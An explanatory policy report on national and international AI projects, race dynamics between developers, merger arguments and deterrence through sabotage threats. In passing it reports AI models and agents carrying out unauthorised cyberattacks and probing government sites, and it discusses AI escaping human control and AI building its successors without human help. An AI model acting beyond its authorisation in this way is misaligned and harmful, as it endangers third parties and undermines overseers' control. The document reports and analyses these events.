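# National and International AI Projects as a Response to Dangerous Races

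## What a national or international AI project is

A national AI project is a programme in which one government builds the most capable artificial intelligence or directs others in building it. In an international AI project, several governments jointly fund and oversee the work. As of early December 2026, both remain proposals, and companies build the leading systems.

The idea has two groups of supporters with different aims. Some researchers hope that a single project would relieve race dynamics, their term for the pressure on competing developers to give up safety for speed because a rival may get there first. Some officials want a project so that their own country wins. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime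 effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to human-level AI. The same organisation could serve either purpose, and much depends on details such as who may stop the work and what happens to developers outside it.

### The technology and its builders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can draft a contract, write software and search a network for security flaws. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models now solve complex, multi-step problems independently and write their own internal code, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Companies apply the term to only some of their own models. OpenAI calls Astra its new frontier model and Sol an efficient model for everyday work in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

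Such a model contains a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. When a user types a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, using a great many multiplications and additions, to produce an answer. Developers find the weights by training the model, which means repeatedly running it on huge amounts of data, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. Training is slow and very expensive, but copying the finished weights is quick and inexpensive, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers give the weights away, while others limit who can use their models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in a single week of November, Baidu published the weights of a new model and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

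Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, and 10,000 such chips working together at full speed would need just under four months. Proposals to license or forbid AI development usually set a size limit, expressed as an amount of compute or a number of chips. Compute is an imperfect measure, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute", which accounts for those improvements.

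Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Some definitions are stricter than others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a detailed plan for such a project, defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence means AI beyond the human level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a rough indication of current capabilities. Hong gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

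Three American companies lead the field: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with its Gemini 4 models. Meta and xAI also build large models, as do Alibaba and Baidu in China. The leaders are close together. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Astra matches Fable on Epoch's capabilities index and trails it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. A week later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Because the gaps are so small, each company has reason to worry about its rivals' next releases.

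### Four questions inside one word

People who disagree about whether governments are "nationalising" AI often agree about the facts. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) concludes from equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on state purchasing and the allocation of computing power that nationalisation has already begun. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* covers much of the same ground and finds the United States "not close to formal nationalization", though well into a softer kind. It suggests asking who has custody of the systems, who can authorise their release and who makes the final decision.

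In the strict sense, nationalisation is a state taking ownership of AI development. Four separate questions make the looser uses easier to sort out:

- Who owns the project? The owner holds the shares, the data centres or the weights, and has a claim on the profits.
- Who directs it? Someone decides what to train, who may use the result and when to stop.
- Does anyone forbid other projects? A state can do this by law, or by keeping the necessary chips from everyone else.
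- How many states take part, and do they have a real say?

Who owns an AI project, who directs it, who builds it and how many countries belong to it are separate questions. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel but received no seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Beijing influences private AI firms without needing to own them, through registration rules, purchasing and access to computing power, a practice that The Cairo Review calls "state steering". In Forethought's plan for an international project, member states would forbid frontier training outside the project but still hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to do the building. The number of members can also mislead readers about who has control, since the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes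 in that plan and could decide most matters alone.

### The main forms

| Form | Owner | Who directs the work | Other frontier projects | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Companies | Companies, within the law | Continue under the same rules | Usually one |
| State equity stake | Private investors and the state | Management, and the state if its shares carry votes | Continue | Usually one |
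| Contracts and orders | Companies | The state, for the work it orders | Continue, unless the state takes their chips | Usually one |
| Centralised national project | The state, companies or both | The state | Stop at home, continue abroad | One |
| Open laboratory of the CERN kind | Member states | Member states and scientists | Continue | Several |
| International project | Member states, perhaps with companies | Member states | Depends on the agreement | Several |
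| Exclusive project | States, companies or both | The members | Stop above the size limit, wherever the members can enforce the ban | One or more |

Regulation means binding rules for developers who otherwise operate independently. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 does not meet this definition. It provides for internal and external auditors, but AP describes it as voluntary, so a signatory could abandon it.

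The rights attached to an equity stake matter more than its size. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that a public fund hold 50 percent of the big AI companies and give the public a say in the technology's future. Dolan points out in *Automatic for the people?* that even a minority shareholder might use its influence, or add to its stake until it has control.

A government can control AI companies without owning them, through contracts and orders. The main American tool for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse reads it as letting the government compel a company to accept contracts that national defence requires, and letting the president control the distribution of the materials and services needed for the work. A president who sent the available chips to one project would in effect ban all other frontier training. Whether the act allows this without Congress or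 the courts is disputed.

A centralised project replaces several competing developers within a country or alliance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways for the United States to create one: nationalise existing developers, set up an independent government project, or form a public-private partnership. According to the paper, any of these would probably have to prevent unauthorised development to succeed, for instance by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries. A centralised project would therefore be exclusive to some degree, at least domestically.

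A "CERN for AI" is a looser idea, named after the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. Governments would share the cost of equipment and scientists would publish what they find, but nobody would have to close a competing laboratory. Darryl Wright, in a 2023 course project, complained that some of these proposals are vague and that it is unclear whether they aim at safer AI or more capable AI. The aim matters because a laboratory that trains frontier models is one more competitor, while one that studies how to control them may help every competitor.

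An international project, in the narrower sense, aims to develop advanced AI under the oversight of several governments, and it would probably guard its results closely. It may or may not also be exclusive, meaning that frontier development outside the project is banned. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) observes that proposals for an international project generally include such a ban. The ban applies only where the project's members can enforce it, and the proposal known as MAGIC would extend it to the whole world.

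### Some borderline cases

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...*. If the government held these shares as Kalash recommends, in a separate fund with limited or suspended voting rights and no power over what the models produce, it would own part of each company without directing any of them.

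A compelled military contract lets a government direct part of a company's work without changing the company's owners or competitors. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. If the government had forced Anthropic to supply its models on military terms, that would have been such a contract.

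A public computing centre, such as the National AI Research Resource planned in the United States, belongs to the state, but the researchers who use it choose their own work. It becomes a government AI project only when a public body also trains and governs models, an arrangement that *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) calls "public AI".

Supplying models to a treaty organisation does not make a company an international project. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure use). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that the head of NATO's communications agency talks, as a customer would, of comparing "competing solutions" and making purchasing decisions. OpenAI would count as an international project if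 the allies paid for the training and had the authority to stop it.

### Which forms could affect a race

A race needs at least two developers, each close enough to worry about the other. To ease the race, a government has to reduce the number of competitors, hold all of them to the same limits, or give the front-runner enough of a lead to slow down. A passive stake does none of this. If the public owned 5 percent of OpenAI, the company would still have the same reasons to fear Anthropic's next model. The stake could indirectly do harm if a government that profits from AI companies became reluctant to regulate them. A public computing centre and a supply contract with NATO also leave the competitors in place.

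Direction matters more, but a state that slows only one company may hand the lead to another. Regulation avoids this if it binds every competitor. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that regulation could reduce racing between several Western projects without merging them. A centralised project would remove domestic competitors, though China might respond by speeding up. An exclusive international project could also remove foreign competitors if the states able to build frontier models join and the members can detect cheating. National measures may therefore be enough for a race between companies in one country. In a race between states, a project that leaves out the main rival can help only by affecting the size of the lead and how the rival reacts.

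### The aims that supporters claim

Supporters expect three benefits, the first of which is less racing. Forethought argues that even a temporary monopoly would let the developer slow down at the most dangerous stage, when a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. This assumes that the people in charge would use their lead to be cautious, and a government that founded the project to win might not.

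Supporters also expect better security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rates a national project as potentially the most secure option because it can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and networks. It rates a US-led allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than a company. However, governments could provide or require much of this protection without taking over the developers.

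The remaining aim is public control over a technology that may reshape the economy and the balance of military power. Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely on the current course, as quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a weapon of mass destruction does not belong in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer counters in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. Government control is also not necessarily public control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expresses confidence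 in the security of a national project, but warns that it would concentrate power and that its leaders could misuse it to undermine democracy.

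## How competition can make AI development less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, the danger depends mainly on how far ahead the leader is, how many competitors there are, how much they dislike losing to each other and what they know.

### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect this outcome because the race is already over.

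Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without hating its rivals, as with a company that would go bankrupt if it came second, or a government that expects to be at the winner's mercy.

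Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and it can then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to e·s > Δ.

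The leader has to lower its own safety until the laggard has nothing to gain. This happens at a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the size of the lead and e is the enmity. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can keep full safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the laggard can beat a leader that takes full precautions by dropping its own safety to just under 0.8. Its expected payoff is then almost 0.8, compared with 0.6 from losing. The leader cuts its safety slightly to get back in front, the laggard goes lower again, and so on. When the leader reaches 0.5, the laggard would have to go below 0.3 to win, but it can already expect 0.3 from losing (0.5 × 0.6), so it stops. The leader then wins with a 50 percent risk of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, so the risk is 80 percent. With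 an enmity of 0.2, it can take every precaution and the risk is zero.

The more capable team wins in all three cases, so taking fewer precautions does not change who wins. At an enmity of 0.4, it halves both teams' expected payoffs, from 1 to 0.5 for the leader and from 0.6 to 0.3 for the laggard. Both would prefer to keep full precautions, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

### Mergers, competitors and information

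A merger could reduce the risk by lowering the enmity between the teams, since they would share the project's success, and by giving the merged project a larger lead over everyone else. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 and an enmity of 1. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so the risk is 90 percent. If the top two merge, their lead over the remaining team is 0.6 even if they gain nothing from working together, and the risk falls to 40 percent. But if the two weaker teams merge and catch up with the leader, it loses its lead and stops taking precautions. Whether a real merger would enlarge the lead is uncertain, and a merger of American companies would not by itself make China less afraid of losing.

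Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how the risk changes with the number of teams and what those teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2.

| Enmity | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
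|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More competitors usually mean more danger, but they can slightly lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take big risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4 percent.

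In the model, the race is always safest when teams don't know how they compare, because a strong team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has no particular reason to take extra risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, a close second pushes even a very capable leader to take risks. Because of public benchmarks, AI companies in 2026 are closer to full information than to ignorance, and the leading AI models are almost equal in capability.

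The harm here comes from information about capability, so this is not an argument against all transparency. An inspector who confirms that a rival has maintained its precautions could help competitors keep an agreement, but the model does not include agreements. Secrecy could also backfire because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, it makes trust harder to build.

### An experiment with human players

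*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how real people, rather than the model's calculating teams, behave in a simple race for money. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more each round. Two safe players got 1 unit each and two unsafe players got 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one got 2.4 and left the opponent with 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.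 But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

These rules strongly tempt players to make unsafe choices. In a nine-round game with a 90 percent maximum, two players who always chose safety would get 59 units each, while two who never did could expect about 7 each. But a player who made a single unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose safety would win outright and could expect about 99.

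From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's general taste for gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly twice as high after the opponent had chosen it.

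The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both sides had just played safe, but this result is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players whose own last choice was unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more inclined to take risks. Even the influence of the opponent's move is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057) in a regression that allows for differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested on new data.

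The experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. It cannot show how much danger competition adds, because every participant had a rival. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Companies and governments also differ from strangers playing a 20-minute game for a few pounds. They can talk to their rivals and sign agreements, and they answer to boards, courts or voters, which may make them more careful. But they also have far more to lose by coming second, which may make them take more risks. They may well match a rival's behaviour as the players did, but the experiment's percentages do not apply to them.

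### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic's changing promises suggest that real companies feel this pressure. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is similar to the model, in which the size of a developer's lead determines how cautious it can be without being overtaken.

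Calls for a coordinated slowdown followed. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* made one in July, and Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was advancing drastically faster because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, and that AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

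- Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The limits on speed depended on coordination, and Amodei said some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He argued that companies could slow down together without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

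Sam Altman replied that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, though a company that did this would still be racing. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how President Trump rejected a slowdown and how China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. In the model's terms, enmity between the two states looks high.

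Executives may have motives besides safety for asking everyone to slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that regulating frontier developers would let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can also call for collective restraint without giving up much, so its actions when rivals have not agreed to anything are better evidence of its motives.

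On that test, the record of 2026 is more encouraging than the model. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, AP reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed government sites, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models, and that no safety incident caused the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

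These decisions show that a developer can slow down even if others don't, contrary to the simplest version of the argument. A developer may fear an accident enough to stop on its own, especially after a near miss. The delay was still a real setback. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

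The pauses were also limited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued and will make up for part of the delay. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models after promising a slower pace, and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic's decision does not oblige Google to slow down.

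Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Some of the difference may come from caution about a new procedure, since Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait. But the difference is what one would expect from a company willing to wait two weeks on its own, and much longer if its rivals have to do the same.

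Competition can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If safety attracts staff and customers, it does not always slow a team down, although the score c − s assumes that it does. A comment under *ai arms race* on the forum LessWrong makes the similar point that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. Competition works best at encouraging precautions that outsiders can see and that bring benefits quickly. It offers less protection against a rare disaster, because a company can skip the relevant precautions for years without losing customers.

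Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and so encourages others to race too. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would help show whether competition or optimism about AI motivates Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes three reasons Amodei gives against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns competition. If the other two are enough for him, Anthropic would keep building superintelligence even if every rival agreed to pause.

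### If the winner does not take everything

In the model, the first AI ends the race permanently. In the market of 2026, however, companies release new models every few months, the ranking changes, and a company in second place can still attract customers and investors. It is also unclear whether the first superintelligence would give a country lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that spies could steal the advance, rivals could develop countermeasures, and new inventions would still have to go through procurement and production. The paper also finds little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and argues that the United States would be unlikely to have loosened its controls on chip exports if it were determined to win.

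This objection is serious because enmity is low if coming second is tolerable. With a lead of 0.2, a fall in enmity from 1 to 0.2 cuts the risk from 80 percent to zero. However, developers act on what they believe about the prize. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. There is also some reason to think a small lead could grow. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A developer who expects this to continue has more reason to fear being a few months behind.

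The model assumes a single winner, and only that winner's AI can cause a disaster. This understates the risk in one respect, because if several developers build dangerous systems, each adds its own risk. If two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster and the risks are independent, the chance that both avoid it is only 81 percent. The least cautious developer may then affect the overall risk more than the leader does, and a careful developer with a long lead would remain in danger unless it could stop the others or defend against what they build.

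## Whether merging AI projects would reduce racing

A government could end the race between its own AI companies by merging them into one national project, or by closing all but the leader. The argument that this would make AI development safer has four premises:

1. Competition between a country's AI companies makes them less careful.
2. A merger would end that competition.
3. The merged project would have more computing power than any one company, and so a larger lead over foreign rivals.
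4. The people in charge would use the larger lead to be careful.

A merger could reduce competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but worsen the race between the United States and China. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider both races in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note they describe as rough.

### Competition at home

Competition seems to make developers less careful, though how much is uncertain. It also has some benefits that a merger would remove. Forethought points out that rivals have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems, and to publish safety research in order to look responsible. Scrutiny by rivals is limited, because a company usually can't test another company's model until it is released, and the most dangerous work may happen before then.

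A merger would not end all competition. Teams inside the project might compete for chips, or over whose design goes into the next model. This should be less dangerous than a race between companies, because the project's director can order both teams to stop, while a company cannot order its rivals to.

A more serious objection to premise 2 is that a government could reduce racing without a merger. It could, for example, require companies to get a central body's approval before training much more capable models. If such rules worked, a merger would add little. Forethought expects a single project to reduce domestic racing, but for this reason perhaps not by much.

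The United States currently has only a voluntary accord, though. Forethought accepts that its analysis could be wrong if good regulation is very unlikely. But a government that had failed to regulate the companies would then run the merged project, so a good outcome depends on competent government either way.

### The lead over China

Pooling chips should speed up the work. Suppose that three companies have 100,000 chips each, and that each company's number of chips triples every year. A merged project would have 300,000 chips immediately, a year before any of the companies would have had that many alone. It would get this boost only once, and the boost would be smaller if customers still needed many of the chips. The project could also save computing power by training one model instead of three similar ones.

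The United States has more chips to pool than China does. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that the gap in available computing power remains significant. The commission attributes the gap mainly to American export restrictions.

Other effects of a merger would slow the project down. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation, since there would be fewer projects. China might also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to whether the gains would outweigh the losses, because it built an industry almost from nothing, while an AI merger would reorganise companies that are already working at full speed.

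China's response matters just as much. It could carry on as before, or merge its own developers and speed up. The new American lead would be the old lead, plus the months the United States gains from its merger, minus the months China gains from its response. The table shows this calculation for an invented example in which, without mergers, the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 45.

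| Effect of the merger on US progress | China's response | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months faster | None | Month 30 | Month 45 | 15 months |
| 6 months faster | 10 months faster | Month 30 | Month 35 | 5 months |
| 6 months slower | None | Month 42 | Month 45 | 3 months |
| 6 months slower | 10 months faster | Month 42 | Month 35 | China leads by 7 months |

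The lead grows in only one of these cases, from 9 months to 15. If both countries speed up, the lead shrinks and everyone has less time to prepare.

Forethought's best guess is that China would speed up and try harder to steal the project's weights. This could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete, which the USCC's finding about computing power somewhat supports. But UA.News also reports that Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The US Commerce Department has issued a rule to stop this.

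China can also catch up by learning from American models. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from these models. One way to extract capabilities is to train a model on another model's answers. A faster American project would then help its Chinese rivals go faster too, unless it restricted who could use its models.

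### Whether the project would slow down

Premise 4 is that a project can gain time later by moving fast now. A project that is 15 months ahead when AI reaches human level could spend a year on safety research and still be first. According to Forethought, the crucial time for such a pause is between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Even if the pause happens, going faster means less progress on safety at every level of capability before it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. A month of research on human-level AI may well be more useful than a month on today's models, since human-level models are closer to the dangerous ones and can do some of the research themselves. But the project gets those months at human level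 only if its leaders are willing to stop.

This premise has the least support of the four. A project founded to beat China may find it hard to pause, and Forethought warns that pausing could become politically harder even if the lead were larger. Officials who had won money from Congress by promising victory would have to explain why the project was standing still while China caught up. They would also have to estimate the lead from incomplete intelligence, and might find it safer for their careers to assume that China was close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to pause some of their work in 2026. After a merger, a single government decision would determine whether anyone in the country paused.

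Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, and that no one should be very confident it would be good. Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power without much reducing the risk that AI escapes human control or much improving America's chance of reaching AGI first. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects.

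This conclusion depends partly on how likely one thinks each danger is. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent might accept more concentration of power in return for less racing. To favor a merger, though, they would still have to believe it reduces racing overall, and they would have even more to fear from a faster race with China.

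### Arguments in favour of one project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes merging AI projects into a "CERN for AI" that would put precautions before speed. It would go further than looser proposals of that name by becoming the leading developer of advanced AI. A small coalition of companies and countries would start the project, and others would join over time. They would work together on highly secure chips and data centres, then on safety research and an agreed plan for building more capable systems. They would wait until this was done to develop AI well beyond human level and share versions of it with the world.

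Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging. Experts in safety and security are scattered across many organisations, so the best security engineer helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable AI. A project far ahead of the others would also have "breathing room" to take its time over safety, because a small, reckless competitor would be too far behind to overtake it even by ignoring safety.

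This order of work answers part of Forethought's objection, because the coalition would not begin by pooling its chips in an obvious attempt to race ahead. However, the coalition would need a clear lead to have time for caution, and it might not have one until it had pooled its computing power. While its members were still working on security and safety, they could be racing one another and everyone outside, so they would need some other reason to hold back. Brundage is not sure his plan is right. He thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed proposal that suits the interests of companies and countries.

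Another argument for merging is that each extra project adds its own risk of disaster, however hard the projects race. If five projects each run an independent risk of 5 percent, the combined risk is about 23 percent. A single merged project would then be safer than the five together, even if merging raised its risk to 20 percent.

The benefit of merging is probably smaller. AI companies use similar methods and data, so they may all make the same mistake. If they always failed together, five projects would be no more dangerous than one. A national merger would also leave China's projects in place. And if pooling chips let the merged project reach AGI sooner, it would have less time for safety research, which could raise its risk. The argument for merging is strongest for accidents specific to one developer, such as those caused by careless managers, because fewer developers would mean fewer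 chances of a bad one.

### A national project in a race between states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that no start-up could be trusted with it. He also argued that a two-year lead would leave room for safety, which a two-month lead would not. His case therefore depends on the project gaining a larger lead and using it carefully.

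*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a national AI project for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. It argues for better security partly on the grounds that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, the American lead may be smaller than it looks, and a merger would not by itself remove the spies.

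In November 2024, the USCC made 32 recommendations to Congress. The top one was a government programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The government would offer companies multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before less urgent ones. According to the USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), this measure is meant to ensure that the project "receives national priority".

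Despite its name, a programme of this kind need not merge AI projects. Several companies could hold contracts and compete for the next ones, so the government might speed them all up without ending the race at home. The political setting also made restraint less likely. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. At the time, neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI.

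### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that rivals would act to stop any one state from building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning and answer its critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not trust a promise never to use them. They would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would also have the means, because AI companies have weak security, chip supply chains are fragile, and the largest data centres are hard to put underground.

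The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make it a stable form of deterrence by discussing their limits, strengthening their responses step by step, and checking one another's projects. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Hendrycks told Lawfare in an interview that a Manhattan Project strategy was no longer robust because no one could assume that either country had a substantial lead.

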